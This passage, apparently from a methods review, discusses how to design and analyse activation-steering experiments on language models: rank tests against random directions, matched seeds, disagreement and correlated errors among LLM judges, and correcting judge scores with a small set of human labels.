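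Papers often use only a few random directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one random direction and the part of it at right angles to the steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the steering vector already, so these two controls are almost the same vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random directions, and its main standardised effect, averaged over models and behaviours, ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on the direction. The effect of a random direction seems to depend on the model. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, a fully random plane had little or no effect in five of six models.

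A rank test can show whether a steering vector outperforms random directions in general. The experimenter measures the vector and B random directions in the same way and counts how many random directions do at least as well as the vector. The one-sided p-value is

p = (1 + number at least as good) / (B + 1)

If the vector is no different from a random direction, it is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so its probability of coming first is 1/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that tests of this kind are exact even with a limited number of random draws. With one random direction, p can't be lower than .50, and with five it can't be lower than .17. Reaching .05 takes at least 19 directions, or 39 for a two-sided test.

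Nineteen random directions are a bare minimum because the vector must beat all of them to pass the test. If 2% of all random directions would outperform the vector, it has only a 68% chance of beating all 19. With 99 directions, the vector can pass even if four do better, and the power rises to about 95%.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran such a test on a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts). They planned to correct for comparisons with three kinds of random direction at a significance level of .01. With 100 directions of each kind, the smallest possible adjusted p-value would have been 3/101, or about .03, so they used 320 of each. Testing this many was practical because they read the outcome from the model's internal scores for two fixed answers, without generating text or using a judge.

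None of the 320 ordinary random directions matched the vector's effect, which gives an adjusted p-value of 3/321, or about .009. On average, though, those directions produced 26.5% of the vector's effect, so comparing the vector only with no steering would have overstated how much of the effect was due to its particular direction.

The result also depends on how the experimenter draws the random directions. Luo and colleagues built another set using the same procedure that produced the real vector, except that they randomly swapped the positive and negative examples within pairs. Four of these 320 directions beat the real vector, and the comparison was not significant at the .01 level. All four were close to the real vector, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). A vector that beats ordinary random directions is therefore better than an arbitrary one,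 but many related vectors might work about as well.

Generating and scoring text for every direction takes more compute. The random arms in the OLMo experiment contained 600 stories across six strengths, enough to test 20 directions with 30 stories each at a single strength. With 30 stories per direction, the average difference from no steering has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so this design would suit effects as large as those at strength 16 better than the smaller effects at strength 4.

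Random directions also need the same tuning as the vector. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steered with fixed coefficients but could steer effectively when the coefficients adapted to the context. If an experimenter reports the vector's score at the best of six strengths, they should also report each random direction's score at its own best of the six. The rank test then accounts for the selection, because every score in the ranking was selected the same way.

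### What matched seeds do

Jung and colleagues used the same 100 seeds in every condition. A seed fixes the random numbers used to pick each token. When two models assign similar probabilities to the next token, the same random numbers usually lead them to the same choice, so the two conditions share some of the random variation, and that shared part cancels in the difference between them.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out the gain. Matching seeds lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two scores. If r is the correlation between the generation noise in the two arms, the variance of a paired difference for a single vector becomes

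V = ω² + 2[(1 − r)σg² + σj²/J]/K

In the earlier example with one generation and one judge call, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of prompts needed from 227 to about 156. Matching doesn't reduce effect variation or judge noise, and the K generations for a prompt still need K different seeds.

In experiments on benchmark questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that matching reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% for very similar models, by 40% in one comparison of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and by essentially nothing for very different models. A weakly steered model is very similar to the unsteered one, but most of those savings came from multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. In a long response, the two texts diverge soon after the first token that differs, and the same random numbers then apply to different sentences. Stronger steering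 makes the first difference appear sooner.

The OLMo stories averaged about 1,200 tokens and had about nine events each. There is little sign that matching helped much. If each event had a 40% chance of being social, independently of the others, the difference in the percentage of social events between two unrelated stories would have a standard deviation of about 23 points. The published intervals imply standard deviations of 19 to 23 points at strengths 1 and 2 and about 25 at strengths 4 and 8. The comparison is rough because events in the same story are probably not independent.

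Reusing the same seeds didn't fully reproduce the unsteered stories. Jung and colleagues generated the unsteered arm again for each strength, and the average length varied between 1,192 and 1,218 tokens, possibly because of small numerical differences between runs. If the six unsteered runs are close to independent, averaging them for each seed before comparing them with a steered arm would cut the variance of the difference by about 40%, without any new stories.

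Matching seeds takes no extra work when the experimenter runs the model locally, and it doesn't change the average score in each arm. But the sample size calculation should assume that r is zero unless a pilot with responses of the planned length shows a smaller variance.

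## Three judges that disagree

Scoring the same responses with a second judge model might give a different steering effect, so experimenters sometimes use a panel of judges. How much a panel helps depends on what the judges disagree about, because adding prompts will average out some kinds of disagreement but not others.

### Disagreement about individual responses

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether responses to risky requests were safe. The responses came from four other models, which answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Dropping three refusals left 141 prompt-response pairs, or items. Each judge classified every item eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This took 50,760 judge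 calls and cost about $12.

Messing's variance model treats each label as the sum of separate parts for the item, the wording, the judge, the temperature and several pairings of these, plus a remainder. The item-by-judge part is the disagreement left after allowing for how strict each judge is overall and how unsafe each item looks on average.

This part was the largest, at 43.9% of the total variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges agreed on most items, and nearly all the disagreement came from a few borderline ones. The 43.9% figure is only a rough guide, because it ranged from 33% to 45% when Messing left out one judge at a time and rose to 87% under a different statistical model for yes-or-no labels.

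The model's main use is to predict the precision of designs that nobody has run. Let N be the number of items, W the number of wordings, M the number of judges and R the number of repeated calls. Leaving out small terms for temperature, the variance of the average label is

σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/W + σ²_item×wording/(NW) + σ²_item×judge/(NM) + σ²_wording×judge/(WM) + σ²_rest/(NWMR)

Each variance is divided by the number of independent draws that the design averages over. Messing compared 360 designs this way. Moving from one wording and one judge to three of each, with the same 141 items, cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judgments. Using all five wordings and eight repeats required 120 times as many judgments as the simplest design and cut the standard error by only another 3%.

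Doubling the number of items would cut the variance by 38.7% rather than 50%, because the wording and wording-by-judge terms are not divided by N. A naive interval, calculated only from the spread between items, ignores those terms. As items are added, it keeps narrowing while part of the error stays the same size, so it contains the true value less and less often, as Messing's simulations show. On the safety data, the naive 95% interval covered the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for an interval that used the full model.

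The item-by-judge term has N in its denominator, so adding items reduces the error from the largest source of disagreement in this study. The statistical model doesn't include disagreement between judges about a whole system, such as one judge being unusually harsh on a particular language model's answers. Messing names this as a limitation. Some of the 43.9% may be disagreement of this kind, since the items came from four language models.

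### Disagreement about the steering effect

When the same judge scores both arms, any constant leniency cancels, but judges can still disagree about the size of the effect. Suppose a humour vector mostly adds puns, and one judge gives puns high humour scores while another gives them low ones. The first will report a larger effect than the second, however many prompts they score.

Let τ be the standard deviation, between judges, of the average effect each would report with unlimited prompts. The variance τ² measures judge-by-arm disagreement. If M judges each score every response J times, the variance of the estimated effect, averaged over judges, is

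τ²/M + [ω² + 2(σg² + σj²/(JM))/K]/n

The first term doesn't contain n, so even with unlimited prompts the minimum detectable effect falls only to 2.80 × τ/√M. If τ were 3 points, for example, this limit would be 8.4 points with one judge and 4.9 with three.

The floor applies to claims about the average effect over all similar judges. For such claims, the ordinary confidence interval from one judge has the same fault as Messing's naive interval. Under the illustrative variances used for the single-vector experiment, the one-judge interval contains the average effect about 87% of the time with 57 prompts, 68% with 227 and 42% with 907.

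Adding judges can require far fewer generations than adding prompts, because all the judges can score the same responses. With 227 prompts and one generation per arm, three judges make 1,362 calls and can detect a difference as small as 6.7 points. One judge making the same number of calls needs 681 prompts and three times as many generations, and can detect only differences of 8.9 points or more.

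Giving each judge a third of the prompts requires even fewer judge calls. This design takes 454, the same number as an experiment with one judge, and lowers the minimum detectable effect from 9.8 points to 7.0. Both responses to a prompt must go to the same judge, or differences in leniency between judges will no longer cancel. The drawback is that each judge's estimate rests on about 76 prompts, so the experiment shows much less clearly whether the judges disagree.

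In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between repeated runs of one judge was about one-thirteenth of the variance between judges. Extra calls to the same judge would have helped little, because they don't reduce τ².

### Estimating the disagreement from the same judges

The floors of 8.4 and 4.9 points assume that the experimenter knows τ. One judge provides no information about τ, and three provide very little. If three judges' effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 1.6 to 19 points.

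A t-test accounts for this uncertainty with a higher threshold for significance. With three judges, the average effect must be 4.3 estimated standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96. The next table shows the consequences when τ is 3.

| Judges | Detectable with unlimited prompts, τ known | Detectable with unlimited prompts, τ estimated | Detectable with 227 prompts, τ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | No test possible | 9.8 |
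| 3 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

Having to estimate τ doubles the floor for three judges but raises it only slightly for ten. An experimenter who can use only three judges could take τ from earlier experiments with similar judges and traits, though the result then depends on how similar those judges and traits are.

A t-test on the judges' average differences also misses some of the error when the number of prompts is limited. All the judges score the same responses, so an unusually favourable set of prompts raises all their estimates together, and the spread between judges doesn't show it. With 227 prompts, the standard error from this shared variation is about 1.6 points. A mixed model with random terms for prompts and judges accounts for both sources of error, but its confidence intervals can still be too narrow when there are few judges. Messing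 found that with about three levels of a random factor, 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, and recommends a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model.

### How far judges disagree in practice

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward ten personality traits and had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same responses from 0 to 100. The effects below are each judge's average score at a steering strength of 2 minus its average without steering.

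| Trait | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | +32.8 | +30.5 | +33.9 | 1.7 |
| Consistent | +28.4 | +29.5 | +26.8 | 1.4 |
| Solitary | +31.9 | +30.9 | +33.0 | 1.1 |
| Dependable | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Careless | +93.4 | +92.7 | +94.1 | 0.7 |
| Self-interested | +13.1 | +13.6 | +12.5 | 0.6 |
| Calm | −0.6 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
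| Outgoing | +52.3 | +52.2 | +51.9 | 0.2 |
| Compassionate | +6.3 | +6.1 | +6.5 | 0.2 |
| Nervous | +83.8 | +83.7 | +83.5 | 0.2 |

The standard deviation between judges, pooled over the traits, is about 0.9 points, and about 1.0 at a strength of 1. If τ were 0.9, the floor would be 2.5 points with one judge and 1.4 with three. Most effects are far larger than that, so the choice among these judges hardly matters for them, but it does matter for Dependable, where the judges disagree about whether steering raised or lowered the trait.

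For Inventive, Claude gave the unsteered responses the highest average of the three judges and the steered responses the lowest, so the two gaps add up when one average is subtracted from the other. This may be because some judges use a narrower range of the scale. If so, the judges would disagree more about larger effects and agree when steering does nothing. The table doesn't support this as a general rule, since the judges agree closely on the very large effects for Nervous and Outgoing.

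Feng and colleagues don't report standard errors for these scores, and some of the spread must be judge noise. They tested each trait on 20 held-out questions. If the judges scored ten responses per question in each arm, judge noise alone, with the illustrative σj of 8, would produce a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The true τ for these judges could therefore be well below 0.9.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found larger disagreements among judges rating 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt configurations). With one judge and unlimited items, the smallest difference distinguishable from noise was 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale of 0 to 5, depending on the set of questions. These thresholds are 1.96 standard errors, so they correspond to a τ of roughly 4 to 11 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

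Those figures probably overstate the disagreement in a typical steering experiment. The systems differed more from one another than a weakly steered model differs from the unsteered one, and the nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, excluding these three cut the disagreement variance by about 60% relative to the variance between systems. The illustrative τ of 3 is therefore larger than Feng and colleagues' data suggest and smaller than Anand's data suggest.

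How the judge is asked also matters. When Anand asked four judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for scores, their disagreement about systems accounted for less than 2% of the variance between systems. With scores on MT-Bench, it accounted for about 25%, even among the six current judges. The comparison experiment was small, with 11 systems in the final analysis, but the gap is large. An experimenter could show a judge the steered and unsteered responses to a prompt and ask which is funnier.

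The result would be a win rate instead of a difference in points, and judges who agree that steered text is funnier may still disagree about how much funnier. Each pair would also need judging in both orders, because in Anand's experiment a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

### One named judge or judges in general

Whether τ belongs in the standard error depends on the claim. A claim that steering raises the humour score given by GPT-4.1-mini concerns one fixed judge, so the formulas for a single vector apply without a floor. But if the claim is that steering raises humour as judged by language models in general, the judges in the experiment are a sample, just as the prompts are, and the variance should include τ²/M.

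Messing treats judges as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately and there is no meaningful population to sample from. This argument is strong, since experimenters usually pick from a short list of well-known models, and a variance estimated from three of them is very uncertain. A fixed judge also makes experiments easier to compare, provided the exact version stays available. If people label some of the outputs it scores, the experimenter can correct that judge's errors without knowing anything about other judges.

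*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) instead treats its raters as random, to generalise beyond the ones it used. The case for doing this in steering is that readers rarely care how one particular model scores humour, providers retire models, and the next laboratory may use a different judge. If the effect disappears when the judge changes, the original result depended on the judge as well as the steering vector.

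An analysis that treats judges as random must state which judges the sample represents. Anand found that one judge scoring answers to unlimited MT-Bench questions could reach a reliability of at most 0.60 if the population resembled all nine judges, and 0.80 if it resembled the six current ones. On this scale, 1 means that differences between systems account for all the variation in their average scores.

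For most steering experiments with three judges, a claim about those three is easier to defend than a claim about judges in general. The experimenter can report each judge's estimate with its own confidence interval and claim an effect only if all three are significant at the 5% level. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the true effect on any one judge's scores is zero, the experimenter can claim an effect only if that judge's test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring all three to be significant lowers power, and the conclusion applies to a fourth judge only to the extent that the reader believes that judge is similar.

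### Why similar judges count as fewer

Language models train on similar data and often make the same mistakes, so the design effect that applied to AxBench's grouped responses applies to a panel of judges too. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, the effective number of judges is

M / [1 + (M − 1)r]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote of 100 people supplied the correct label for each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

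The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel. If one judge is known to be more accurate for a trait, averaging its scores with those of weaker judges may therefore reduce accuracy.

Other panels show similar losses. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) counted as about 3.5 independent votes. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026) had 21 combinations of model and prompt, which counted as about 2.6. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, three judges from one family would count as about 1.5 and three from different families as about 1.8, so mixing families helps only slightly.

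These correlations describe errors on individual items. Errors about the size of a steering effect could be more or less correlated, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose each judge's error about the effect, measured against careful human ratings, has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the correlation between judges' errors is 0.39. Three judges are then equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The floor is 6.5 points, compared with 4.9 for three independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not bring it below 5.3.

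The experimenter would not see most of this problem in the judges' scores. The shared part of the error moves all three estimates in the same direction, so the standard deviation among them would typically be only about 2.3 points. The close agreement in Feng and colleagues' table is therefore good evidence that those three judges are interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they are right. An experimenter can detect bias shared by every judge only by comparing the scores with something outside the panel, such as human labels.

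## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human labels

A panel of automated judges can agree well with people and still produce a false result. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays by students learning English, from a public collection scored by trained raters. The essays covered four topics, and the raters' average scores for each topic, on a scale of 1 to 5, ranged only from 3.06 to 3.15, not a significant difference (p = .47).

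Six judge models from six providers then scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. In the demonstration, an imagined researcher follows common practice and compares the panel's scores with human scores for 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. The quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.66. A widely used convention classes this as "substantial agreement", so the researcher runs the usual tests on the judges' scores. The overall test gives p = .00019, and three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly.

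Differential judge error caused the false finding. The panel scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high on average and essays on another 0.06 points too low. When Arawjo used the 120 human-scored essays to correct the analysis, the overall p-value rose to .31. Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the median kappa was 0.63, and the corrected overall test was significant in 5.0% of cases. The correction barely changed the size of the largest difference between topics. It removed the false finding mainly by accounting for uncertainty in the judges' error.

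Arawjo picked these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the demonstration shows that such errors happen but not how often. Arawjo also compared separate groups of essays, whereas a steering experiment compares two responses to the same prompt.

### Why high agreement doesn't protect a comparison

Arawjo also simulated judges with many combinations of bias and random error. For five-point ratings, uncorrected tests produced the most false positives when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, and the rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human scores. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa reduced false positives, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37% of the time. The exact rates depend on the biases Arawjo gave the judges, so the pattern is more informative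 than any single figure.

Better agreement can make matters worse, as a small example shows. Suppose an experiment has 200 prompts and steering has no effect. The difference between human ratings of the two responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the judge scores steered text 4 points too high. These values are illustrative, and only the judge's random error changes between rows.

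| Standard deviation of the judge's random error in a paired difference | Correlation with human differences | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0.45 | 24% |
| 20 points | 0.71 | 52% |
| 5 points | 0.97 | 78% |

The bias is the same in every row. When the judge is noisy, the error bars are often wide enough to hide it. A precise judge has narrower error bars, so the bias is mistaken for a steering effect. Correlation can't reveal this bias because it ignores constant offsets. Weighted kappa counts an offset as disagreement, so when kappa is almost perfect, very little bias can remain and the false positives disappear.

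In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) calculate how biased a judge's yes-or-no labels can be at a given level of agreement with people. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of responses, its measured rate can be up to 5 percentage points too high or too low, because all its errors may go in one direction. If the errors go in opposite directions in the two arms, the measured difference between the arms could be wrong by 10 points. To rule out an error of 2 points in that difference, agreement would have to exceed 99% in both arms.

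### Subtracting the judge's error

An experimenter can instead measure the judge's error on some of the prompts and remove it from the result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For a paired difference, it works as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. The judge scores both responses to all 1,000 prompts. The average paired difference is 14 points.
2. The experimenter draws 50 of these prompts at random, and people score both responses to each without knowing which one is steered. Their average difference is 10 points. On the same 50 prompts, the judge's average difference is 15, so its estimated error is 5.
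3. Subtracting 5 from 14 gives a corrected effect of 9 points.
4. The standard error has to include the uncertainty in both averages.

Let N be the total number of prompts and N_lab the number of labelled prompts, meaning those with human labels for both responses. If σ_H² is the variance of the human differences and σ_e² the variance of the judge's error in a difference, the corrected effect has variance

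σ_H²/N + σ_e²(1/N_lab − 1/N)

The first term is the variance the experiment would have if people had labelled all N prompts. The second is the variance added by labelling only some of them. The second term is zero if the judge makes the same error on every prompt, however large, because one labelled prompt would then be enough to measure the error.

If human and judge differences both have a standard deviation of 20 points and their squared correlation ρ² is 0.6, the judge's error has a standard deviation of 13.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected effect runs from 5.2 to 12.8. The judge's scores alone would give a much narrower interval, from 12.8 to 15.2, but it would be centred on the wrong value. The 50 human-labelled prompts alone would give an interval from 4.5 to 15.5.

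Subtracting the whole of the judge's error isn't always best. If the judge is very noisy, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the result can be less precise than the human labels alone. PPI++, a refinement of the method, therefore gives the judge's scores a tuning weight λ:

corrected effect = human average on the labelled prompts + λ × (judge's average on all prompts − judge's average on the labelled prompts)

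The bracket shows whether the labelled prompts are unusual. In the example, the judge's average is 1 point higher on the 50 labelled prompts than on all 1,000. Steering therefore probably worked slightly better on those 50, and the human average of 10 is probably slightly too high. A weight of 1 lowers the estimate to 9, as before, and a weight of 0 leaves it at 10 without using the judge's scores.

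The variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance between human and judge differences divided by the variance of the judge's differences. This is the slope of a straight line that predicts the human difference from the judge's. Here λ is 0.77, which gives an effect of 9.2 points with an interval from 5.6 to 12.9. For yes-or-no labels, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate using only the labels, and not the content of the prompts, is more precise.

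The experimenter has to estimate λ from the labelled prompts, and the estimate is unreliable when there are few of them. Arawjo's software package, Evalstats, stabilizes the estimate by shrinking it toward a target, which can reduce power by a few percentage points when the judge is very accurate.

Correction can also reveal an effect that the judge's scores hide. In a second demonstration, Arawjo simulated scores for 60 pieces of written feedback, each produced with and without a set of rules for plain writing. The rules raised true quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also shortened the text, and the simulated judge scored longer text higher by just enough to cancel the gain. The difference in judge scores was −0.08 points (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98), even though the judge's agreement with human scores was 0.83. With 15 labelled pairs, the corrected difference was 1.43 (0.53 to 2.32).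 Arawjo chose the size of the bias to hide the effect, but steering often changes response length, so a similar bias could easily affect a steering experiment.

### How many human labels the judge is worth

With the best λ, the variance of the corrected effect is that of the labelled prompts alone, multiplied by 1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N). The judge's scores therefore have the same effect as extra human labels. The effective number of labelled prompts is

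N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge paired differences. With 1,000 prompts, 50 of them labelled, and a ρ² of 0.6, N_eff is 50/0.43, or about 116.

To plan an experiment, the experimenter starts from the number of prompts that human labels alone would require. Detecting a standardised paired difference of 0.3 (6 points in the example) with 80% power requires 88 prompts. Setting N_eff to 88 and solving for N_lab gives about 38 labelled prompts. Each prompt needs a human label in both arms, so the judge reduces the number of human labels from 176 to 76. Judging more prompts would save few additional labels, because as N grows, the required number of labelled prompts only falls towards a minimum of 88 × (1 − ρ²), or 36.

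The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ², with 1,000 prompts in total.

| ρ² between paired differences | Effective labelled prompts from 50 | Labelled prompts needed to detect 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 72 |
| 0.34 | 73 | 61 |
| 0.4 | 81 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 116 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 208 | 19 |

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of ρ². If 50 labelled prompts yield an estimate of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.75. The study would need 55 labelled prompts at the lower end of that interval and 24 at the upper end. An experimenter who wants to avoid an underpowered study should plan with a value near the lower end.

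Dorner and colleagues prove a further limit for yes-or-no labels. If a model's true success rate is at least as high as the judge's rate of agreement with the true labels, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. The same limit applies to rare outcomes, because swapping "yes" and "no" changes neither the agreement nor the correlation. The limit therefore applies to a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time in an arm where 90% of responses are refusals. In their experiments, savings larger than a factor of two were rare and occurred only when strong models judged much weaker ones. Steering experiments often use a judge much stronger than the steered model, which is usually small, but that doesn't guarantee that the judge is good at recognising the trait.

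### How well judges match people on steered text

The 0.34 row of the table comes from AxBench. Yang and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues had five people each score 30 steered responses from six methods. The correlation between judge and human scores was 0.58, and 0.58 squared is about 0.34. If that value held for paired differences, using the judge would reduce the number of labelled prompts needed from 88 to 61. The estimate is imprecise. If all five people scored the same 30 responses, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.28 to 0.78.

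The larger problem is that 0.58 is the correlation for individual scores, not for differences between arms. A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores just because some prompts lead to more of the trait in both arms. Pairing cancels that variation between prompts but leaves the judge's separate errors on the two responses.

Suppose that human scores have a variance of 400, of which the two responses to a prompt share 300, and that the judge adds an independent error with a variance of 100 to each score. The squared correlation between human and judge is then 0.8 for scores but only 0.5 for differences. With 50 of 1,000 prompts labelled, an experimenter who used the correlation for scores would expect about 208 effective labels but get about 95. Differences may instead correlate better than scores if the judge misreads a prompt's topic in the same way in both arms, because the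 error cancels. An experimenter should therefore calculate ρ from the differences within labelled pairs.

Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate responses on AxBench's three scales and compared their ratings with those of a judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The rank correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.55 for the concept, 0.55 for relevance to the instruction and only 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77% of the responses the top fluency rating, while the judge gave 59% of the responses the middle rating. On average, people rated fluency 0.33 points higher on the scale of 0 to 2. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to this difference in strictness and to the large share of top ratings, which leaves little variation to correlate. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the judge's fluency scores any more useful for correction. If the correlation for paired differences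 were also 0.19, 50 labelled prompts combined with judge scores would give about the same precision as 52 labelled prompts alone.

The people and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order but disagreed on the size of the gaps. Both gave the new method an average AxBench total of 1.01, but one gave the runner-up 0.50 and the other 0.66, so the new method's measured lead was either 0.51 or 0.35. This difference may be partly due to chance, since there were only about 60 responses per method.

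### Rules of thumb for planning

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponded to a kappa of about 0.6. At that level, the correction multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 in the least favourable case. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2, which corresponded to a kappa of about 0.43, because the average multiplier in the least favourable case was only 1.06.

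By this standard, the AxBench correlation falls between "worthwhile" and "too poor". But the simulations used generic scores rather than scores of steered text, and the thresholds do not factor in money or labeling time. If an experimenter has already paid for 1,000 judged pairs and each human label takes ten minutes, a gain of 1.2 may be well worth having.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and evalstats applies its minimum of 15 items to the labelled set too. In a paired experiment, Arawjo's recommendation means labelling both responses to at least 30 prompts. The 19 labelled prompts in the last row of the table are therefore too few in practice, even though the formula allows them. With very few labels, estimates of the judge's error are unstable, and the corrected result can be worse than one from human labels alone.

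A small labelled set may also contain no judge errors, especially with yes-or-no labels. The calculation then treats the judge as perfect, and the interval becomes too narrow. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition to the labelled set, one that the judge scores too high by the smallest possible step and one that it scores too low by the same amount. This leaves the estimated bias unchanged but gives it some uncertainty.

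### Labelling more where the judge predicts poorly

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) derives the same sample size formula from research on missing data. In Kim's two-stage design, the judge scores every item, people score a random subset, and the analysis treats the remaining human scores as missing. The analysis predicts a human score for every item from the judge's score. For each item that people scored, it then adds the difference between the actual and predicted scores, divided by the item's probability of selection. Poor predictions make the result less precise but don't bias it, because the experimenter set the selection probabilities and so knows them exactly.

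Items don't all need the same probability of being labeled by humans. Kim's example has 1,000 items in two groups of 500. The judge predicts human scores well in one group (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly in the other (ρ² = 0.3). Matching the precision of a study with 200 human-scored items takes at least 94 labels, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. If human scores vary equally in both groups, the best sampling rate in each is proportional to √(1 − ρ²).

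Kim compares this with a design that requires 195 labels, but that design labels far more items in the group where the judge is already accurate. By the same formula, labelling both groups at an equal rate would require about 102, so the real saving is 8%. Across all the cases Kim examined, the saving over equal rates was at most 12.9%, and barely 2% when the two values of ρ² were 0.6 and 0.3.

If a pilot shows that the judge is less accurate on repetitive responses, the groups in a steering experiment could be prompts whose steered responses are coherent and prompts whose steered responses are repetitive. The saving from unequal rates is small compared with the uncertainty in ρ² from a typical pilot, so equal rates are a reasonable default. Unequal rates are more attractive when the experimenter also wants to learn how the judge behaves on damaged text.

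Kim and Arawjo disagree about weak judges. Kim argues that high agreement isn't a prerequisite, because the formula shows how many labels a judge saves at any value of ρ². At a ρ² of 0.2, for example, it predicts a gain of about 1.23 when 50 of 1,000 items are labelled. The gains in Arawjo's least favourable simulations were much smaller, so an experimenter shouldn't rely on small predicted gains when deciding how many labels to buy.

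### What the correction can't repair

The labelled prompts must be a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities. Suppose an experimenter labels the 50 prompts with the largest judged differences. Many of these prompts rank high partly because the judge's error on them happened to be large and positive. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, an unbiased judge would appear to overstate the effect by about 9 points on those prompts, and subtracting this apparent error would make the result about 9 points too low. The tuning weight corrects this only if the relation between human and judge differences is linear. Labelling one prompt's steered response and another prompt's unsteered response causes a different problem, because neither prompt then has a human paired difference.

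The experimenter also mustn't use the same labels to improve the judge. If the experimenter learns from the labelled responses that the judge misreads sarcasm and adds a line about sarcasm to its instructions, the judge will probably become more accurate on those 50 prompts than on the other 950. The correction will then underestimate the judge's error. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments of this kind as a violation and recommends setting aside separate labelled data for building the judge.

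The correction replaces the judge's bias with whatever bias the human raters have. Random disagreement between raters only lowers ρ, which increases the number of labels needed, but the disagreement can be large. In the AxBench study, the correlation between two human raters was 0.57, so even a judge that perfectly reproduced the average of many raters would have a correlation of only about 0.75 with one of them. Extra human ratings, like extra judge calls, are usually better used on new prompts than on rating the same responses again.

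Systematic disagreement between raters is more serious because, like disagreement between judge models, it sets a floor on the size of effect an experiment can detect. If the average effect varied between raters with a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, an experiment with two raters couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 5.9 points. Dividing the labelled prompts among more raters lowers this floor without adding ratings, as it does with judges.

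## Showing that steering did no damage

Researchers who show that steering changed a trait often add that it did no other harm, for example because coherence scores with and without steering didn't differ significantly. That result doesn't support the claim, because in the usual test the experimenter assumes there is no difference unless the data contradict that assumption. Small experiments rarely provide enough evidence to reject it, so testing less makes it easier to report that steering was harmless. In the earlier example with 25 prompts and an illustrative standard deviation of 20 points, the test misses a 5-point difference 76% of the time.

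Even in an experiment with adequate power, a nonsignificant result doesn't show that steering did no damage. With 349 prompts, the usual test has 80% power to detect a 3-point loss. An observed average loss of 2 points wouldn't be significant, but its 90% confidence interval would run from 0.2 to 3.8 points, so the data wouldn't rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

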